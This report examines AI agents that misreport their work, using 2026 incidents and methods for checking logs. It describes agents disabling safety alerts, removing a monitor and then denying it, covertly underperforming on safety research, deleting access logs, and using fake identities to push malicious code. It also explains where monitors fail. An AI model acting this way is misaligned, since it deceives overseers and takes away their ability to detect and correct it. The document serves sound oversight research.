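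Large undetected tampering before 13 July seems unlikely, mainly because of the visible preparations and the silence on the board. Tampering between 13 and 19 July is harder to rule out. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure during those days, which could have given them new ways to reach the logs, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period.

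## Other cases in which an agent's account and its record differed

The agents in the July incident expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. In other cases from 2026, agents gave users or strangers false or incomplete accounts of what they had done, and their motives are less clear. The table compares five of these cases.

| Case | What the agent did | What it told people | Where the facts were recorded | Motive |
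|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3 October | Switched off safety alerts | It had sent no messages, which was true | The changed settings and the monitor's saved findings | Unexplained |
| OpenAI, 6 October | Removed a safety monitor from a program | It had not removed one | The changed code and tests | Unexplained |
| OpenAI, safety research tasks | Did less than on similar tasks | Obstacles had stopped it, some of them imaginary | Results on matched tasks | No evidence of a strategy |
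| Asymmetric Security's report, March to September | Collected data from 55 websites and hid or deleted traces | Not reported | What remained of the web records | Could not be established |
| UK AISI, July | Tried to get malicious code into a public project | Posed as several people and edited its earlier activity | Network traffic, then transcripts | To finish its task |

### Monitoring switched off during ordinary work

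On 3 October, an OpenAI researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback that employees had posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the software the agent was working on included a monitor for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's users or developers want. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and had the sub-agent switch the alerts off.

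The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, which was true. The monitor also kept saving its findings, so anyone who looked could still read them. But staff who relied on alerts would have received none, whatever the monitor found, so the absence of alerts should not have made them any less suspicious.

Three days later, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version that had no monitor. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring, even temporarily. But when Astra passed the job to a sub-agent, it asked only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent.

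An overseer who read only the sub-agent's instructions and work would have seen an agent doing roughly what it was told. The rule had weakened when one agent passed it to another, much as rules can disappear in compaction. Asking whether the program passed its tests would not have helped either, because the new test passed only if the monitor was gone.

Astra reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about it, Astra replied, "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. The word "enabled" allows a narrower reading, that the monitor was not switched on at the time. OpenAI still treats the answer as false, and its safety researcher Marcus Williams called it a lie, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

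OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically, and neither received P0, the company's highest severity rating and the only one that alerts its security team immediately. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring off. The company was still monitoring the agent, but not what it had launched. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer for its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any kind of workload that lacks a documented case for how it is monitored.

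OpenAI is considering two explanations. One is overzealous instruction-following, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The other is what OpenAI calls "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". The company says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

There is some evidence for each. Both agents had an instruction that seemed to justify what they did. In Sol's case, 82 messages had followed the researcher's instruction, which may have made its original purpose less clear. But both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay, and both had been told or warned to keep it. Sol had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Astra's denial is harder to explain as zeal, because the user's question was direct and a truthful answer would have broken no instruction. The denial could still have been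 an honest error if Astra no longer had the change in its context.

To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works). In a paired evaluation, for example, researchers could give agents two versions of the copying task, one where the reference code lacks a misalignment monitor and one where it lacks an ordinary component such as an error counter. If agents removed the two equally often, excessive loyalty to the reference code would be the better explanation. If they removed the monitor much more often, OpenAI would have reason to suspect they were avoiding oversight.

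### Obstacles that did not exist

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings of a later OpenAI report on a problem that the company's monitors did not flag. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety and alignment work, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its visible reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

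The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent otherwise.

This is the most worrying of the five cases for people who rely on logs. In the October cases, anyone who opened the settings or the code could see what the agent had changed. Here, each action looks like the work of an agent struggling with a hard problem, and a summary would probably describe it that way. Researchers can see the difference of six percentage points only by comparing many similar tasks.

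Williams says OpenAI has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He offers a simpler explanation, that the model finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The gap between the two kinds of task grew by half when the researchers added instructions to be careful. This fits his explanation fairly well, because a warning could make a hesitant model more hesitant, but it doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. Either way, a user who believed Astra's reports would have blamed the obstacles for the poor results.

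Newer models still give unreliable reports of their work. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less reliable at explaining what it had done during a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Most omissions reveal little about intent, but leaving out a known obstacle is more serious than leaving out a routine file read, because most users would want to know about the obstacle.

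### Traces on other people's systems

In the next two cases, some of the evidence was on systems that neither the developer nor the tester owned. On 1 October, Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, published a report about OpenAI agents that had collected data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that most of the data was public and that the investigation had started only days earlier.

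The agents opened private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, and these accounts concealed their searches. They also created temporary email inboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the agents then deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. Digi24's *Raport alarmant* reports that, because of the missing evidence, Asymmetric could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

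Asymmetric could not establish whether the agents meant to hide anything. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said they might have been deliberately covering their tracks, but the firm also considered that constraints in a test exercise might have caused the behaviour. A temporary inbox is weak evidence of concealment by itself, since an agent without an email address might use one for convenience when it needs to open an account. Deleting access logs would be stronger evidence if the agents' task gave them no reason to do it. OpenAI told reporters that most of the activity involved routine research, such as reading public web pages to answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

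In Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, Zainab Ali Majid, another of Asymmetric's co-founders, points out that OpenAI holds most of the records of the agents' reasoning, which might settle the question. METR wants independent researchers to be able to see such records after serious incidents, run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Reproducing it would be particularly useful here, because researchers could remove the test constraints and see whether agents still deleted the logs.

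More is known about an incident at UK AISI, because the institute had its agents' transcripts when it investigated. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to attack a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

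They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would begin without such help.

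In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used several invented identities to pressure a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer, and that the agent used another identity to discredit the student. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

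The agent was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but other agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed. UK AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gives more weight to the set-up. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her point explains the attack better than the edits, which came after people had objected in public. But an agent that believed the maintainer was part of the exercise might have thought the edits were too.

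UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so general security monitoring took up to three days to catch this incident. OpenAI did better in September. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed in time to stop the run, and halted similar work while it investigated. Although the network restrictions failed, the case is evidence that monitoring can work when it covers the right activity.

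### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is the largest collection of such cases. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR graded each for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid being found out). METR began collecting the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control.

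In 25 of the 44 incidents (57 per cent), the agent both overreached and deceived. In five (11 per cent), it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in any of the 44 effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied".

That condition matters because UK AISI had no monitor built to watch its test, and in OpenAI's October cases the agents weakened the monitoring itself. In that respect, the OpenAI cases go further than anything in METR's collection, although neither agent is reported to have altered its own transcript. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that missing monitoring was the common failure in this summer's incidents.

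The percentages describe a selected set of incidents and are not rates of deception. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, picking the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three came from OpenAI. This difference probably reflects how much detail each company publishes at least as much as how its models behave.

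Claude Opus 4.7 also did part of the grading. METR assigned each incident to one of four broad levels, and the model scored it within that level, partly by how hard the deception would have been to detect. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. Its scores could not change the level METR chose, but adding a grader from another developer would be a useful check.

### Which cases involve log shaping

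None of the five cases in the table clearly involves log shaping.

Astra's denial on 6 October was false, and the code contradicted it. Sol's report on 3 October was accurate but left out the important fact. Sol's change stopped later findings from reaching people, and Astra's removed the software that would have produced them. Neither change fits the definition of record tampering, because the existing records were unchanged, but a later query could still return nothing.

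The other two incidents involving outside websites come closest to tampering. The Mythos 5 agent altered the public traces of what it had done, and the agents in Asymmetric's report deleted access logs or made them unavailable. UK AISI could reconstruct the Mythos 5 incident because it had the transcripts as well as the altered material. Asymmetric had less to compare, which is one reason its conclusions are weaker. In its case, "tampering" describes the effect on the records rather than a known intention.

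Astra's work on safety research is the closest case to log shaping. The sessions were in the logs, the monitors did not flag them, and the agent's descriptions of obstacles gave an innocent explanation for its poor work. To show that this was log shaping, OpenAI would need evidence that Astra wrote those descriptions because of who might read them. If Williams is right that the model was merely reluctant, it could have produced the same record without considering who would read it.

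### The cases nobody found

These cases may be unrepresentative because they were all discovered. An incident that an agent successfully conceals is less likely to appear in any collection. METR acknowledges this and says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

Five of METR's 44 incidents involved deception that might have survived closer review. The true share of such incidents could be higher if people discover and report them less often than the rest.

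| Chance of discovering a well-hidden incident, relative to the others | Well-hidden share of all incidents |
|---|---|
| The same | 11% |
| Half | 20% |
| One fifth | 39% |
| One tenth | 56% |

Nobody has measured the relative chance, so any of these rows could be close to the truth. The calculation also can't estimate the number of incidents in which an agent successfully erased the evidence. METR found none, and multiplying zero by any correction gives zero, even though these incidents would be the hardest to find.

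Publication can push the figures the other way. A developer that discovers fifty minor rule violations and one elaborate lie is likely to describe the lie in more detail, and METR included public incidents only if it had enough detail to grade them. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, which may have had the same effect. The known incidents could therefore overstate the share of incidents that involve deception but understate the share in which deception succeeded.

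The number of known cases is also small compared with the amount of activity. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews tens of millions of interactions. The handful of published incidents could mean that misconduct is extremely rare, or that it is more common but seldom noticed.

People found each of these cases through an effect they could observe without relying on the agent's report. UK AISI noticed unusual traffic, a student recognised malicious code, and OpenAI's researchers saw that Astra's work was worse than it should have been. An agent that opened a private file during its normal work and did nothing with the contents might have no such effect. The transcript would still contain the file access, but no outside event would prompt anyone to look for it.

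## Checking a summary against the raw action record

Overseers can find many omissions by comparing a summary with the action record. The investigators of the July incident did something similar when they traced 100 messages back to transcripts, although they were testing a collection of records rather than a summary. The check is reliable only if the action record is complete and accurate, which overseers have to verify separately.

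### The procedure

No published tool appears to carry out the whole check, but researchers have tested several of its steps.

1. Software gives every recorded action a number and stores the action's result with it.
2. The summarizer writes the summary as separate claims and cites the numbers of the actions behind each one.
3. A second model reads each claim beside the cited actions and decides whether they support it.
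4. Software lists every action that no claim cites.
5. Software applies fixed rules to the uncited actions, such as flagging any that touched a file outside the agent's permitted folder.
6. A person reads everything the rules flagged, and a random sample of the other uncited actions.

A system needs to test the summary's citations to catch unsupported claims, and list the uncited actions to catch omissions. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe a log-reading program that accepts a fact from a model only if it appears word for word in the log. They note that this stops the model from inventing values but not from omitting them.

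The citation test also needs a strict standard, because an action can concern the right file without proving the claim. Sun and colleagues score evidence against three requirements in AgentMonBench, their benchmark for reviewer models. The evidence must support at least one necessary fact without contradicting the claim, show that fact directly so that the reader doesn't have to infer it from events elsewhere, and cover every fact in the claim. Their instructions distinguish planned actions from executed ones, attempts from successes, and reading a file from changing it.

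An agent that reported passing tests without running any would fail this standard because it would have no test run to cite. The summary that listed a killed script's work as complete would also fail if the recorded result included the exit code.

### Two good scores and a missing fact

Suppose the company with private files asks an agent to tidy the sales reports in one folder. The agent takes 400 actions. The summary's 20 claims together cite 388 of them, so coverage is 97 per cent. The second model finds that the citations support 19 of the 20 claims, or 95 per cent. The other claim is that the agent checked every total, when it had checked about half.

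An overseer with a pass mark of 90 per cent would accept this summary, even though three of the 12 uncited actions opened files in the personnel folder, which the agent had no permission to access. The rule about permitted folders flags all three. The other nine actions listed the contents of the reports folder.

Coverage is a poor measure of this kind of omission because it gives every action the same weight. If the summarizer had also mentioned the nine folder listings, coverage would have risen above 99 per cent and the summary would still have left out all three personnel files. In a run of 4,000 actions, the same three omissions would lower coverage by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Overseers learn more from the list of uncited actions than from the percentage.

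The random sample is meant to catch acts that no rule anticipated. If nobody had written a rule about folders, a person who read four of the 12 uncited actions would have a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three. Reading 20 actions drawn from all 400 would give only a 14 per cent chance, so it makes sense to sample the uncited actions more heavily.

A summary can cite an action and still misdescribe it. Suppose the summarizer had cited the three personnel files under the claim "read related files for background". Coverage would rise to 98 per cent, no uncited action would break a rule, and the second model might well accept the claim, since the agent did read some files. But the overseer would still not know about the personnel folder. Something like this happened in the July investigation, when a write-up mentioned a malicious change to a repository without making clear that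 it was malicious.

One remedy is to run the fixed rules on every action, cited or not. Another is to limit how many actions a single claim can cover. The reference answers for real sessions in AgentMonBench cite only one or two pieces of evidence, chosen so that removing any of it would leave some fact unproved. Applying that limit to every claim would be impractical, because 20 claims with two citations each could cover only 40 of the 400 actions. A workable version might let one claim cover a long series of routine edits in the permitted folder, but require a separate claim for each deletion, each message sent outside the company and each file opened outside that folder.

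### A small experiment with misleading summaries

In a small experiment posted on an online forum, one model summarized a document under instructions to leave out a fact, invent one or give one a favourable slant. A second model then looked for the deception, both with and without the source text.

| What the reviewer could read | Omission caught | Invention caught | Slant caught |
|---|---|---|---|
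| Summary only | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | no result |
| Summary and source | no result | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The summarizer's honest reasoning | no result | no result | 10 of 10 |

The reviewer's verdict also varied between tries when it saw only the summary. When the summarizer's reasoning was misleading too, the reviewer detected the slant in none of ten tries on one text and in seven to nine on another.

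The experiment used two short sets of documents and ten tries per condition. Five catches in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 81 per cent for the true catch rate. The post gives no false alarm rate for honest summaries, so the reviewer may have been guessing. The table also has no figure for omissions when the reviewer had the source, which is the case that matters most for checking agents' logs. A document is also easier to compare with its summary than a long agent run is.

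The failure on slanted summaries is still worth taking seriously because it fits the example of the personnel files. A reviewer that compares facts finds nothing wrong when a summary includes all the facts but describes them misleadingly. Fixed rules don't have this weakness because they don't depend on the description.

### The behavior graph

A program can do the numbering and grouping without a model. Sun and colleagues built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to help reviewers. In it, a program divides a transcript into units, each with an identifier, its original text and its position in the log. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit, and each tool call forms a unit with its result.

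The program then groups units into behaviours, each consisting of something the user asked for, the actions the agent took in response, and what the agent said about them. It decides which units belong together by following explicit links in the log, such as the identifier that connects a tool call to its result. It also groups behaviours by task, and links each task to the next and to any earlier task explicitly mentioned in it.

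No model chooses which actions to keep at this stage, so a harmless-sounding description can't cause an action to be dropped. But the reviewer model reads the agent's messages alongside its actions, and could still accept the agent's account of them.

For a real session, the reviewer receives the user's requests and all the behaviours in one call, arranged by task, with the latest marked as current. It must name the decision the user most needs to confirm, explain the practical effect and cite one or two units. Software rejects any citation of a unit the reviewer could not have seen. For a body of code, the graph instead links conditions, operations and results, and the reviewer searches and reads over several rounds.

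One test in AgentMonBench closely resembles checking a summary for omissions. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from 100 documents describing working software and left the software unchanged. The reviewer had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentioned. The table gives scores for this test, for locating altered code, and for naming the decision that a user later objected to in a real session. Scores run from 0 to 1, with the result for the ordinary record listed before the result for the graph.

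| Reviewer | Finding deleted requirements | Locating altered code | Naming the disputed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
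| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

Across the benchmark's nine measures, the graph raised 67 of the 72 scores, left one unchanged and lowered four. GPT-5.6 Terra became slightly worse at naming the disputed decision and at supporting it with evidence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became slightly worse at finding deleted requirements and at asking useful questions about them. None of these declines exceeded 0.025, and some of the gains were just as small.

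Individual results are weak evidence because Sun and colleagues report no confidence intervals and two other models graded many of the answers. The two graders' scores for whether a reviewer had named the right decision differed by almost 0.1 on average. But they agreed in 40 of 48 comparisons on whether the graph had helped, so the overall improvement is more credible than any individual result.

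The graph helped most consistently with long sessions. Three of the reviewers were scored by session length, and without the graph they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of short sessions but only 42 per cent of long ones. With the graph, all three improved on long sessions, and their combined rate rose by 11 percentage points. In shorter sessions it sometimes made no difference or made results worse. But the median "long" session had about 86,000 tokens, and the research run with 13 million tokens was about 150 times as long.

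Even with the graph, these three reviewers failed to fully identify the disputed decision in 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the reviewer and the grader. In each of these failures, the text they received included the relevant events, so better retrieval could not have helped. This is a reason to check some uncited actions with fixed rules and human reviewers as well as a stronger model.

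The benchmark tests whether reviewers notice decisions that an agent did not disclose, but it does not test deliberate concealment. The reviewer's instructions also stated that each real session contained a decision worth raising, which an overseer of ordinary logs can't assume. An agent that shapes its log could be harder to catch, and nobody appears to have tested the graph against one.

Sun and colleagues also tried the graph in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks with known pitfalls. In one, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed. With the review tool switched on, Codex found that the check had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In another, it found that 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the data meant for testing. In both cases, the claims were wrong even though they were based on real actions.

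The trials provide less evidence about the graph itself. Each task ran once with the tool and once without, and the tool also made Codex stop at set points and work through a checklist, which may have produced much of the improvement. Codex also reviewed its own work, so this arrangement would be a poor safeguard against an agent trying to avoid detection.

### Questions that need no reader

Some log queries don't require a model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a program that reads an agent's log during the run. It adds each event to a list that it never rewrites, which they call an append-only ledger. For each message, tool call and result, it also stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the full text. If anyone later changes the text, the code no longer matches.

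The program uses this ledger to keep a running account of the agent's goal, its unfinished tool calls, the files it has touched and various counts. If a later event shows that an earlier entry was wrong, for instance because a turn that seemed complete was actually interrupted, the program writes a new version and marks the old one as replaced. A short page displays the current account, with links to the source and a note of how far into the log it goes.

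To test the page, Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked two models 70 questions about 12 of their own work sessions. The models scored between 0.85 and 0.87 out of 1 with the page, while the stronger model scored 0.48 with the final stretch of the raw log. The gap was widest when the models were asked which files the agent had touched, where the stronger model scored 1.0 from the page and 0.13 from the raw log. Reading the page also took about 14 times fewer tokens and cost five to seven times less.

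The comparison favours the page. The models reading the raw log saw only the last 58,000 or so of roughly six million tokens in a typical session, about 1 per cent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also designed the questions around the facts that the page displays. They acknowledge this, and add that a program could look up the answers with almost perfect accuracy without using a model.

An overseer who knows in advance that private files matter can have a program record every file the agent opens. If no private files appear in that record, this is much stronger evidence that the agent opened none than their absence from a summary would be. The evidence is weaker if the record has gaps. This program's record covers only the main agent, so it would leave out any file that a sub-agent opened.

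Readers also can't use a running account to answer questions that its designers didn't plan for. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this when they let agents work from the account instead of their full history. Agents that had to add up 120 numbers scattered across files succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with the account, which kept a running total, and in 8 of 30 with the full history. When agents had to alternately add and subtract numbers, the total didn't help. With 60 numbers, they succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the account and 6 of 10 with the full history.

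Several faults in early versions could have produced false null answers. One version displayed only the last 40 of about 61 facts and did not indicate that it had dropped the rest. Another used the heading "complete list" for a list from which the program had removed entries. The fix was to specify which entries each total included. Summaries of agents' logs could likewise give the number of the last action they cover and a count of the actions they leave out.

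Refusals caused a similar problem. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a large model to extract facts from log text, its safety filter refused about 37 of 85 batches, although the entries were harmless and passed when submitted one at a time. A smaller model refused none of the batches. Software that treats an empty reply as "no findings" would record each refusal that way.

### Keeping the individual judgements

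When a model has to judge an action, overseers can at least record how it reached the label. Transect, the UK AISI tool by Pilditch and colleagues, lets users choose one judgement by one model, repeated judgements by the same model, or separate judgements by several models. It stores each answer, the model that gave it and the settings used.

Suppose three models label the action that opened a personnel file. Two call it routine and one calls it possible access to private data. The majority label is "routine", so a search of the labels for private data will miss the action, but a search of the three models' stored answers will find it. This second search also turns up more false alarms, so an overseer might use it only for the most serious questions.

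When a single model does the labelling, Transect can have a second model recheck the labels with low confidence or low agreement, along with a few chosen at random. The random checks matter because a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. Transect records any label that the second model changes.

Pilditch and colleagues leave the final judgement with the human reviewer. They also recommend keeping the source transcripts, the analysis code and the choice of runs, so that other people can inspect the stored results without calling the models again. An investigator who doubts an old null result could then see the exact question and which runs the search covered. Asking again might not resolve the doubt, because the models may give different labels the second time.

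### Agents that report themselves

Developers can also train agents to disclose their own misconduct. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) tested models with hidden objectives. Direct questioning of the trained models revealed those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details.

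In the training, a model answers a factual question, falsely in half of the examples, and then either admits the lie or confirms that it told the truth. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that, as a side effect, the trained model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions. A developer would have to decide whether better confessions justify less accurate answers.

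Other researchers have trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they do something wrong. They tested three models in 15 environments where the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden task. The share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task unnoticed fell from 56 to 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, from 33 to 14 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41 to 9 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong.

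These models are now old, and the training used misconduct that researchers had requested, but GPT-4.1's reporting carried over to scenarios where the agent chose to misbehave without instructions. Under deliberate pressure, neither self-reports nor an outside reviewer was fully reliable, and combining them worked best.

The main objection to self-reports is that they depend on the agent's honesty. Anthropic describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros and admitted it only under direct questioning. GPT-6 Astra gave a false answer even when its user asked directly about the monitor it had removed. A confession is strong evidence of misconduct because honest agents rarely confess falsely, but silence is much weaker evidence that nothing happened, especially when the agent has a reason to hide something.

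Self-reports are therefore best used to raise new alarms, never to cancel existing ones. An agent that reports an action can cite that action's number in the record, and the overseer can check the report against the record as it would any other claim.

### Cost and false alarms

Numbering actions and applying rules takes very little compute. The program from Pakhomov and Nijkamp processed 104 megabytes of logs in 0.4 seconds on one processor core. Testing the citations takes more, because the second model has to read every cited action. If the summary covers most of the run, that means reading most of the record again.

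Pakhomov and Nijkamp paid about $3 per million tokens to have their stronger model read raw logs. At that price, reading the 13-million-token run once would cost about $40, and reading 300 runs of that length each night would cost about $12,000. Most runs are much shorter. An overseer with a limited budget could apply the rules to every action but test only a sample of the claims, plus any about deletions, outside messages or restricted files.

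Testing citations has the same trade-off as splitting a long record into pieces. The length of the run should matter less, but the model can miss harm spread over several individually accurate claims.

People's time is the tighter limit. Suppose 300 runs each leave 12 actions uncited, as in the example above. Reading all 3,600 at ten seconds each would take ten hours. If the rules wrongly flag 1 per cent of them, checking the 36 false alarms at two minutes each would take a little over an hour. Applying the rules to all 120,000 actions in those runs would produce 1,200 false alarms at the same rate, which would take 40 hours to check, so the rules for cited actions have to be narrower.

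Narrow rules take work to get right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planted 48 faults in artificial logs, and their rules detected all of them without flagging any clean logs. On real logs, a rule against unusually heavy tool use flagged runs where that use was justified. A rule about permitted folders could also raise false alarms if ordinary commands read system files outside those folders, so overseers would need to list those exceptions first.

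Reviewer models raise many more false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three such models 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. The last column shows how a null answer changes an overseer's earlier suspicion, if that suspicion was small.

| Reviewer and record | Recall | False alarms | Multiply suspicion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ordinary record | 90% | 88% | 0.83 |
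| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Kimi K3, ordinary record | 50% | 40% | 0.83 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58% | 30% | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3, ordinary record | 46% | 36% | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 54% | 16% | 0.55 |

With the ordinary record, a null answer from any of the three was almost no evidence that a session was clean. The graph improved all of them, though Luna's figure of 0.38 is fragile because it rests on the only 11 sessions, out of 100, that Luna passed. Luna's alarms were also not very informative, since it flagged 84 per cent of the sessions in which nothing needed raising. An alarm from GLM-5.3 with the graph would roughly triple a low initial probability of a problem, so GLM-5.3 is the better choice for deciding what a person should read first, even though it missed nearly half the cases.

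## Keeping records that the agent cannot change

Comparing a summary with the action record is useless if the agent has altered the record to match. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning, actions and other output as untrusted input when considering whether the agent might work against them. In computer security, untrusted input is data that may have come from an attacker, such as text typed into a public web form. A program should check such data before using it and never simply follow instructions it contains.

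Rein also wants developers to treat the systems that record and display this output as security-critical infrastructure. That would mean restricting who can change these systems and testing them for weaknesses. Display matters because overseers read logs through a viewer or a summarizer, and a fault in either can hide an entry that is still intact in storage.

To Rein, current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other telemetry (data that systems automatically record about their own activity). He links to OpenAI's account of the September case in which an agent sent a query to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. Protecting logs is worthwhile even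 if agents are bad at concealment today, because developers have to build secure logging before they need it.

### Five places to keep a record

When an agent opens a file on a company's shared server, up to five systems can record it.

| Where | What it records | What it leaves out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results | Much of what a command does after it starts | Often the agent, if it can edit files on the same machine |
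| The model provider | Text sent to the model and the model's replies | Whether a command really ran as reported | The provider's staff |
| The host machine | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The agent's reasons, and events on other computers | Anyone with administrator rights, which may include the agent |
| A network gateway | The time, destination and size of each request, and sometimes its content | Local activity, and traffic that takes another route | The gateway's operators |
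| The service acted upon | Requests received, the account used and the service's response | Activity elsewhere, and often which agent used the account | The service's operators |

The agent's own software usually keeps the most informative record. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on the computer where it runs. They carried out a series of actions with it on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk at each stage and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the richest source, because they contained messages, reasoning and tool calls. OpenClaw also kept lists of scheduled tasks and sub-agent jobs, and old copies of its settings that could help an investigator find out whether its permissions had changed.

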